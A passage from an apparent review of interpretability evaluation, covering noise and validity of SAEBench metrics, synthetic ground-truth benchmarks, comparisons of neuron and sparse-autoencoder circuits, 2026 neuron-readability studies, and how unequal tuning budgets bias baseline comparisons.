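More runs help. With n runs of each SAE the threshold is t × s × √(2/n), where t has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.27 s for three runs and 1.46 s for five, so five runs would lower the TPP threshold from 0.083 to about 0.031. (The paper prints 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which don't follow from its own formula.)

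The thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more and reports that the standard deviation varied by up to about a factor of two, and by more for some metrics. The SCR score with N = 500 had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE. The GPT-2 figure gives a threshold of 0.24, which is more than the average score of 0.22.

A difference above the threshold shows only that two particular SAEs differ on the metric. It doesn't show that one training method is better, because another training seed could give different SAEs. Comparing all seven architectures also takes 21 pairwise comparisons. At a 5% error rate per comparison, about one of these would exceed the threshold on average even if all seven were equally good.

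Low noise can also be misleading. RAVEL's disentanglement score averages two parts, "cause" and "isolation". The score has a standard deviation of 0.001, but its parts have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. The average can be that steady only if the two parts move in opposite directions from run to run, so the score doesn't show how much the trade-off between them varies.

Chanin then shuffled the decoder columns of a working SAE, so that each feature had the wrong direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because all three use only the encoder. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, SCR from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. The shuffled SAE would be useless for steering or ablation, but three of the metrics with little noise failed to detect this, while the two that Chanin advises against did.

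### Scores during training

Chanin's second test followed the scores while SAEs trained. It used two sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

- four very different SAEs, namely BatchTopK and Matryoshka with K = 50 and K = 100, each trained once on 1.5 billion tokens
- four similar Matryoshka SAEs that differ in one setting, each trained from three random seeds on 300 million tokens

A sensible metric should usually rise as an SAE trains. TPP rose for all four very different SAEs with up to 10 ablated features, but both TPP and SCR fell for all four with 50 or more. With 10 ablated features, Chanin's standard setting, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

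This is strong evidence against the high values of N, though Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that rankings break down at N = 500 and reported their main results with N = 20. The fall at N = 10 is more ambiguous. In the December 2024 release, Karvonen and colleagues observed that absorption gets worse during training. An SAE with more absorption isolates concepts less well, so its SCR score ought to fall. Consistent with this explanation, SCR at N = 10 did not fall for the Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption. Chanin's rule that a good metric must rise during training assumes that every aspect of quality improves, which may be false.

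The four similar SAEs are closer to what researchers usually compare. For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variance into three parts, which come from the variant, the training seed and the fluctuation between checkpoints:

share due to the variant = V(variant) / [V(variant) + V(seed) + V(checkpoint)]

Pure noise gave a share above 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand simulations, and only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. These were squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, the fraction of features that ever fire, RAVEL disentanglement, and sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5. The first three measure almost the same thing, so there are fewer than seven independent signals. The two sae-probes scores barely passed, with shares of 0.27 and 0.25, and sae-probes didn't pass with k = 2, 10 or 16.

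The scores that can separate the variants rank different ones first. One variant had the best squared error in all three seeds, and another had the best sae-probes score with k = 5 in all three. Three seeds would produce the same winner by chance one time in 16, so the sae-probes result isn't certain. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with N = 10, each seed produced a different winner, so training each variant only once could have led to any of three winners.

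Chanin also compared whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With four SAEs it equals

1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

If two metrics rank four SAEs identically except that two neighbours swap places, the squared rank differences sum to 1 + 1 = 2 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. The average correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Sparse probing with one feature and with ten had a correlation of −0.4 on the similar SAEs, although they are two settings of the same test.

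Most of the metrics barely distinguished these SAEs, so noise alone would make their rankings disagree, and the 0.08 isn't enough to show that they measure different qualities. The 0.44 may be somewhat inflated because the average includes many pairs of settings of the same metric. SAEBench can roughly rank SAEs that differ a lot, but it can rarely show whether a small architecture change helped.

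Squared error separated the very different SAEs far better than any of the practical metrics. On squared error, the differences between SAEs were 14 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints, compared with 5 to 7 times on sae-probes and 1.8 times on automated interpretability. This precision doesn't establish that squared error is a valid measure of SAE quality. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the dictionaries from different seeds are hardly more alike than random ones.

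### Scores against known features

To test validity, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality and used *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation in steps. They draw which features are on, with some features far more frequent than others and some tending to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to trees like animal, dog, golden retriever, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of a parent fires at a time. Each active feature i gets a random strength cᵢ, and the activation is the sum of the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts, plus a constant b:

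a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Since the dᵢ and cᵢ are known, the researchers can measure how well an SAE recovers them. One measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each dictionary direction with a different true direction so that the pairs match as well as possible, and averages their absolute cosine similarity. The other, the F1 score, tests whether features fire at the right times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give these results at an L0 of 25:

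| SAE | Variance explained | F1 | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Standard | 0.765 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The two measures of recovery, F1 and MCC, rank the SAEs differently. Matching Pursuit is worst on F1, while the standard SAE is worst on MCC. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka is best on F1 and BatchTopK is best on MCC by a small margin. So even complete ground truth doesn't give a single ranking, because people still have to decide whether accurate directions or accurate firing matters more.

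Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, from five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A sparse-probing task, for example, is to predict whether feature 1,347 is on. Chanin counted a metric as valid if its ranking of the SAEs followed the ranking by either MCC or F1.

Sparse probing tracked MCC reasonably well. On features that the dictionary was wide enough to include, the two had a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the type of task and on k. However, with k = 16, almost all SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the easier tasks can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

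TPP with N = 10 had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. The correlation was 0.42 on features too rare for the SAE to be expected to learn, although a good metric should show no relation there.

SCR with N = 10 had a correlation of 0.65 with MCC, as good as several of the sparse-probing results. But Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and their exact activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Part of the reason may be that a perfect SAE stores a concept in one or two features, so a test that always ablates ten also removes features unrelated to the concept. With N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

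Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the data. SCR's correlation with MCC among trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin considers this range too wide to be sampling noise, but that isn't clear because each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation across five items has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no real relation. Sparse probing ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 on the same versions, and Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an unusual relation between MCC and L0 in that version. The perfect SAE's low rank is better evidence against SCR because it doesn't depend on a correlation.

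### What remains of the benchmark

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and rates sae-probes as the most reliable of the remaining metrics. It had little noise, rose steadily during training and separated different SAEs better than any metric except the reconstruction measures. Chanin attributes this reliability to its 113 data sets and its use of cross-validation, which tests several regularisation strengths on held-out data and keeps the best one for each probe.

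A rough calculation suggests that both matter. If errors on different tasks are independent, going from 35 tasks to 113 should divide the standard deviation by √(113/35), or about 1.8. The added tasks could explain the drop from 0.003 to 0.002 with k = 5, but the drop from 0.009 to 0.001 with k = 1 is much larger than they could explain.

The case for sae-probes is incomplete, though. It uses real text, so the artificial data could test only the general method of sparse probing. It can't detect a scrambled decoder, and an SAE with random weights still scored 0.745 on it, compared with 0.881 for the trained one. It suits someone who wants features that detect concepts, but editing the model's behaviour requires a test of the decoder too. Of the metrics Chanin still recommends, only RAVEL's disentanglement score and the reconstruction measures provide one.

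The audit has limits. The training experiments used one language model and three seeds, the minimum for splitting the variance. The similar SAEs may not have finished training after 300 million tokens. Chanin tested the metrics only in their SAEBench configurations, so the original versions of SCR or RAVEL might behave differently.

### What artificial data can settle

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs rely on the assumption that concepts are directions that can be added together, and the benchmark's artificial data satisfy this assumption exactly. An SAE that fails on these data is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail on a real model if real concepts take another form.

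The argument holds only if the artificial task is no harder than the real one in other respects. The true directions in *SynthSAEBench* are random, so any overlap between them is meaningless, whereas related concepts in a language model may have similar directions. That similarity could make the real task easier or harder.

The choice of data may also affect which architecture scores best. Matryoshka SAEs suit concepts that form trees, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged most of their data's features in trees.

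Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that their benchmark reproduces patterns from real models, including the success of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. This support is partly circular, because Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench comes partly from SCR and TPP, two metrics that Chanin later rejected with the help of *SynthSAEBench*. The lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing is unaffected, so the argument still has some support.

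Tests on artificial data with known features can therefore prove that a metric can be wrong. The perfect SAE that ranked below 11 trained ones is a counterexample even if the data are unrealistic. But these tests can't show how often the same mistake happens on Gemma or GPT-2. They also can't evaluate automated interpretability or RAVEL, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and there is no language model whose answers could change.

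### A benchmark calibrated on another benchmark

When the true features are unknown, developers of a new metric often check it against an existing one. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to measure interpretability without a language model as judge, because a judge can be biased and its answers can vary between runs. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, one story describes an enormously powerful computer and the other describes a useless device that can't add two numbers.

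They average each feature's activation over the two stories separately, giving V₁ and V₂. The contrastive score C is the largest difference |V₁ − V₂| over all features, after rescaling. The independence score I is the largest amount by which a feature's V₁ + V₂ differs from its average over all the pairs. They then subtract a penalty for the number of active features, S:

CE-Bench score = C + I − αS

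Gulko and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the one that gave the best agreement with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. The rank correlation with those scores was 0.55 without the penalty, 0.68 with α = 1, and 0.71 with α = 0.25. The 0.71 comes from the same 48 SAEs they used to choose α, so agreement on new SAEs would probably be somewhat lower.

*CE-Bench* calls the SAEBench scores ground truth, but those scores are a language model's judgements. Wherever the two benchmarks rank a pair of SAEs differently, the tuning treats *CE-Bench* as wrong, even if SAEBench made the mistake. *CE-Bench* gives the same answer every time, but it therefore inherits the language model's errors, and its agreement with SAEBench can't count as independent support for either benchmark. Much of the improvement in agreement may also come from subtracting S. SAEBench's interpretability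 scores tend to be higher at low L0, so the subtraction would raise the agreement even if the stories measured nothing new.

The comparison also left out Matryoshka SAEs, the architecture on which SAEBench's own metrics disagree most, because Gulko and colleagues had no SAEBench interpretability scores for them. Gulko and colleagues recommend using *CE-Bench* as a lightweight filter during development and several metrics for the final evaluation. A stronger check would be to choose α on one group of SAEs, measure agreement on another, and compare both benchmarks with human ratings, such as those from the intruder test in the previous section.

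## How the baseline is set up: neurons against learned features

SAEBench compares SAEs with each other, so it can't show whether anyone needs an SAE. A network already has neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to do much worse. Part of the evidence was a comparison of circuits, but its result changed when other researchers set up the neurons differently.

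### Circuits of features and circuits of neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The task has four variants with different sentence structures, and each prompt is paired with one that switches the subject between singular and plural.

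They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, with 64 times as many features as each vector has entries. They estimated how much each feature affected the choice of verb, kept the most important ones, mean-ablated the rest and measured faithfulness. Then they did the same with neurons. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Ablating only a few features destroyed the behaviour, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

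Having more features to choose from doesn't explain this gap. Each vector in Pythia-70M has 512 entries, so identifying one entry takes 9 bits, while identifying one of the 32,768 features takes 15. Identifying 100 features therefore takes 1,500 bits and identifying 1,500 neurons takes 13,500, which is still a ninefold difference. The result varied by task, though. A circuit of 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

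The weak point was the definition of "neuron". In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define it as any direction aligned with the coordinates of a vector inside the model, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their neurons were single entries of the same vectors that the SAEs decomposed. An entry of an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of all the neurons in that layer rather than a single MLP neuron, even though using the same vectors for both methods seems a natural control.

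### One matrix earlier

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and added MLP neurons in the strict sense, read after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. For each of the four variants, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. They scored every node and then, for many values of k, kept the k highest-scoring nodes and mean-ablated the others. They used public SAEs with eight times as many features as their input vector has entries.

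Measuring neurons one matrix earlier made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an MLP output has four entries, and the only active neuron adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to it. A later layer takes the dot product of the output with that same vector, so each entry contributes 0.25 to a total signal of 1. A circuit needs all four output entries to keep the whole signal, but only one neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 entries, and one neuron can affect all of them.

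The output entries are also close to arbitrary. Someone could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from and write to it without changing the model's predictions. Every output entry would change, but the MLP neurons would stay the same because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Arora and colleagues suggest that this explains the smaller circuits. They also found that the highest-scoring output entries were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. A circuit of output entries therefore leaves out most of the earlier steps.

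Faithfulness has the same zero point and the same maximum for neurons, MLP output entries and the features of an MLP-output SAE. Setting all the units of any one kind to their averages gives the average MLP output. This holds for neurons because the output projection is linear, and for SAE features as long as the SAE's error is also set to its average. Faithfulness isn't on the same scale for SAEs on the residual stream, where ablating everything removes more of the model.

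### Integrated gradients and RelP

Even with the right neurons, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. At this point Arora and colleagues were scoring nodes with integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues had used. Let v be a node's activation on the original prompt, v′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the logit difference between the two verb forms. The score is

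IG(v) = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v at points between v′ and v

The average matters because a gradient describes only the effect of a small change, and moving from v′ to v may be a large change. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes through the model. The result is still an approximation, and earlier work had found it noisy in deep models.

They replaced it with RelP (relevance patching), which needs one backward pass:

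RelP(v) = (v − v′) × ∂m_R/∂v

Here m_R is the logit difference in a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives the same output on the prompt, but it treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants when computing gradients. If the rest were linear, the gradient would be the same at every point and averaging would be unnecessary.

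The remaining product is in Llama's gated MLPs, where each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the layer's input. In the simplest case, the activation is x × x, which rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at x = 1 is 2, so using that gradient alone overestimates the change by a factor of two. Integrated gradients with points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 gives 1.1. RelP halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product, which gives exactly 1.

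The example makes RelP look better than it is, because the only operation in the example is the one that the halving is designed for. In a real model, RelP freezes the attention weights, so it ignores a node's effect on where later heads attend. But RelP only selects the nodes. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so poor selections would have lowered the scores.

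With RelP, about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position, so 200 is a tiny fraction. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help SAEs on the residual stream. Integrated gradients had therefore put neurons at a disadvantage, even though both kinds of unit went through the same procedure. Using the same settings for both methods isn't always enough to make a comparison fair.

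Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the circuit benchmark *MIB*, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. RelP tied with the much older EAP, and both had an average distance of 0.08 from the model's behaviour, although they describe RelP as the best-performing method there.

The main result held when Arora and colleagues scored nodes without partner prompts and when they ablated with zeros. On Gemma 2 2B, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output entries did, and on Gemma 2 9B their circuits were also much smaller. The claim about SAEs is a little weaker for the Gemma models, where they write that neurons "approach" or "remain competitive with" SAEs. They didn't test Pythia-70M, so their results don't show whether neurons would have matched the SAEs in the original experiment.

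### What a circuit's size leaves out

Circuit size, like L0, measures sparsity and has similar problems. It depends on what counts as one node. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes, so a 200-node circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

The SAE's error, ε, is a harder case. It is the part of an activation that the reconstruction misses, and it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the SAEs of Marks and colleagues. If a circuit contains only features, the error stays ablated and the circuit may not work. Marks and colleagues therefore treated each ε as a node that the circuit can include. Each ε counts as one node, like a feature, but it is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted.

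In this invented example, both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.90 on a model with 4,096 entries per vector:

| | SAE circuit | Neuron circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | 90 features + 10 errors = 100 | 200 |
| Separate numbers kept | 90 + 10 × 4,096 = 41,050 | 200 |
| Faithfulness without the errors | 0.55 | 0.90 |

The SAE circuit is half the size of the neuron circuit by the count in the first row and about 200 times larger by the count in the second. Neither count is quite fair, because most of the 40,960 error entries may have no effect on the task. The last row is more useful because it shows how much the interpretable part achieves by itself.

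Marks and colleagues acknowledged that SAE errors can't be fairly compared with neurons, and they also plotted the results without the errors. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a feature circuit could reach. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same for a subject-verb agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance.

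Arora and colleagues kept the rule that an SAE's error can join the circuit as a single node. This favours the SAEs, but the neurons still matched them, so counting errors more strictly could only have helped the neurons.

Circuits of both kinds look much less sparse when measured by edges instead of nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. A circuit with few nodes can still have far too many edges for anyone to follow how the nodes interact.

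A small circuit can also be an artefact of the search. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which pruning networks with random weights produced subnetworks that did well on vision tasks. The post therefore advises against judging circuits only by size and task performance. Arora and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they ranked nodes by a fixed score instead of training a mask to do the task, and they tested completeness on new prompts.

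Circuit size also doesn't measure how hard each node is to understand. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron fires on plural nouns in several languages, which fits the task, but the automatic description of another is about chemical production processes. That description may be bad, but a reader would have to investigate to find out. Marks and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to rate neurons and SAE features, and found the SAE features significantly more interpretable. Those ratings were for the looser kind of neuron, and Arora and colleagues didn't repeat them with MLP neurons. They found that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, but they say a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

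### The neuron studies of autumn 2026

Four pieces published within two months addressed whether single neurons are readable. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons. That project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

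A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Neurons in gated MLPs can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have two clean poles. Those two poles may respond to unrelated things, in which case a researcher who counts whole neurons would still call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata says the 90% also depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing". The increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore combines the effects of newer models, better tools, a smaller unit and a different criterion.

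The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. A language model given the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the description undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron.

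Random text makes the 95% easier to reach. A neuron that fires on Colorado would pass with the description "American places", because few random passages mention American places. Passages about Utah and Arizona would be a harder test. The 73% is more impressive, because the description has to predict activations well enough to replace the real ones. Both figures cover only neurons, so they show that neurons can be readable but not that they are more readable than SAE features.

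Anthropic published two posts about neurons on November 23. One of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines both what makes neurons fire and what they write to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle, though it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs alone. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

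The test only counts unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at once, so a neuron that adds one concept on legal texts and an unrelated one on recipes would pass as long as the two never coincide. The 1% figure therefore doesn't contradict the older complaint about polysemanticity, which was that neurons respond to unrelated things on different texts. It shows that the context usually determines which meaning applies.

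In the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons without labelled data, using the neurons' descriptions, the texts that activate them and what they write. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. So whether neurons work as detectors depends on the baseline, and they are much more useful to someone with no labels than to someone with thousands.

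### Shares, counts and the reply to Goodfire

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon challenged the 92.2% figure. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense models without experts.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, by a factor of 1.4 in Granite and about 6 in Qwen3. Whether larger models look cleaner therefore depends on whether we measure the share or the count. The count is the better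 guide to how much work it would take to explain a prediction.

The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is one and a half times the original figure, though still sparse compared with the dense models.

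The router may also contribute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and sorting the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm had nearly the same effect. inneratom-ai hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model.

The 286,000 neurons per token preserve nearly everything a model predicts about ordinary text, while the 200 in the agreement circuit preserve only the preference for one verb form over another. The circuit has less to preserve because mean ablation leaves in place whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. Neither count can be compared directly with an SAE's L0. In Gemma 3 27B, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 for each of the 62 layers, so an SAE with an L0 of 100 looks far sparser. The comparison would be fair only if SAEs at every layer also kept the rise in loss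 to 2.9%.

### The model, the metric or the definition

The change of definition has the clearest and largest effect of any choice in these studies. Arora and colleagues held the model, prompts and score constant, and circuit size still changed a hundredfold when they moved from output entries to MLP neurons. The camps also differ on whether a unit is a neuron or a pole, and on whether its meaning lies in the texts that activate it or in what it adds to the residual stream.

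The choice of model also affects the baseline, though the evidence for this is less direct. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, were easy to interpret. In a modified architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of them were. If that holds up, some of the early evidence against neurons reflects old architectures rather than neurons in general. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that gated MLPs, which Pythia-70M lacks, may have made language models' neurons sparser.

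Colin and colleagues (2026) had people judge visual features from an image classifier and found that learned sparse features were easier to interpret than single neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Human judgement measures readability more directly than circuit size does, so this is serious evidence against neurons. But Cammarata found that architecture makes the most difference in the deep layers of image classifiers, so it may explain the result. Repeating the experiment on the improved InceptionV1, or on a current language model with MLP neurons in the strict sense, would help test this. The choice of data may also matter, and testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, that it matters most.

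Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the use of different metrics. Arora and colleagues measured how many units a behaviour needs, Tigges and colleagues how well a description predicts a neuron, and Colin and colleagues what people can recognise. Neurons could match SAE features on the number of units needed and still be harder for people to recognise. The claim that a small circuit needs an SAE no longer holds for the models that Arora and colleagues tested. Nobody in this exchange has had people rate both kinds of unit in a current language model, so the claim that SAE features are easier for people to read has not been refuted.

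### Equal care for the baseline

Marks and colleagues handicapped neurons unintentionally. They had developed their method for SAE features and applied it to neurons with as few changes as possible, as most papers do with a baseline. Both the choice of unit and the scoring method turned out to suit neurons badly. A baseline needs the same care as the favoured method, so it should be set up as its supporters would have done it. A supporter of neurons would have measured their activations after the nonlinearity and tried more than one way of scoring them.

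The rule also applies to the newer result. Arora and colleagues helped develop RelP and applied it carefully to neurons, but they used public SAEs that other researchers had trained for general use. They tried two SAE widths on Gemma 2 2B and found little difference, but an SAE trained for this purpose might do better. They also did not test transcoders, which are more comparable to MLP neurons than SAEs on the layer's output are, because transcoders and neurons both represent the layer's computation.

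Arora and colleagues repeated a case study from work on transcoders, in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons, hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into the same six groups that the transcoder study had found. This shows that neurons can support a similar explanation, but not which method needs fewer units at equal faithfulness. They recommend that every new method for learning features include a comparison with MLP neurons. Supporters of neurons should in turn test them against well-trained transcoders.

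## Unequal tuning budgets

Arora and colleagues improved the neuron baseline's results by changing which activations they measured and how they scored them. A baseline can also lose because researchers put little effort into tuning it. Researchers who propose a new method tend to try many learning rates, penalties or layers for it and report the best result. If they run the baseline once with default settings, the gap in scores partly reflects the difference in tuning effort.

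### The best of many tries

Suppose the scores of methods A and B across their possible settings are normally distributed, with means of 0.70 for A and 0.72 for B and a standard deviation of 0.03 for both. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 tries with A should score about 0.756. If researchers try A 20 times and B only once, A should therefore appear better, by about 0.756 to 0.72. With 20 tries each, B should lead by about 0.776 to 0.756.

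Equal numbers of tries don't always settle the matter, because methods also differ in how much their scores vary. Keep the same averages, but give A a standard deviation of 0.05 and B one of 0.02:

| Tries each | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| 20 | 0.793 | 0.757 |

B is ahead with one or two tries, and A is ahead from three onwards.

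Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget. This needs no extra training if the researchers kept the scores from a random search. The best of n tries is at most v only if all n tries are at most v, which gives

E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of observed scores at or below v. With observed scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76 and n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 0.733. This is slightly too low because the formula can count the same try twice. Averaging the higher score over all six pairs of different tries gives 0.743. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one.

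In real results, Dodge and colleagues found crossings like the one in the table. They tested logistic regression and a convolutional network (CNN) with 50 random settings each on rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 tries, and the CNN was better after that.

The extra score from a search can be real or due to luck. If A's scores vary because its settings differ in quality, its best setting will score about 0.756 again, and the remedy is to search equally hard for B. If the scores vary only because of random seeds, a rerun should fall back to 0.70. If half the variance is noise, the rerun should average 0.728.

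### Re-tuned baselines in machine learning

From 2017 onwards, several groups repeated published comparisons in machine learning with more careful tuning. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two newer language model designs, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, which was found by automated search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the regularisation and a few other settings, using about 1,500 tries in one case. The table gives perplexity on a standard news corpus for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

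| Design | Earlier published result | After re-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Random variation explains little of this change. When Melis and colleagues retrained the best settings with new seeds, perplexity varied by only about 0.4, and they regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable. But they tried the LSTM at three depths and the other designs at only one. With a single layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, so the LSTM's lead over NAS in the table depends on the extra depths.

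A baseline can lose a comparison because its settings were tuned on a different corpus. On Wikitext-2, a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters had a perplexity of 83.2 when it kept its settings from the news corpus, worse than the re-tuned NAS (75.9) and Highway Network (79.5). With settings tuned on Wikitext-2, it reached 69.1 and beat both.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found a similar pattern in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers often claimed improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues tuned each of 14 methods with 50 rounds of automated search and averaged ten final runs. With four models combined, the contrastive loss found a correct match first for 68.1% of bird pictures, more than any newer method. It scored 81.8% on cars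 and 73.1% on products, where the best methods scored 85.5% and 76.2%.

Many papers had copied low baseline scores from earlier work instead of running the baseline well. Those scores seem to come partly from an implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set the margin of another old loss to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. The re-tuning wasn't perfectly even either, because all 14 methods used batches of 32 images and FastAP did much better with 256.

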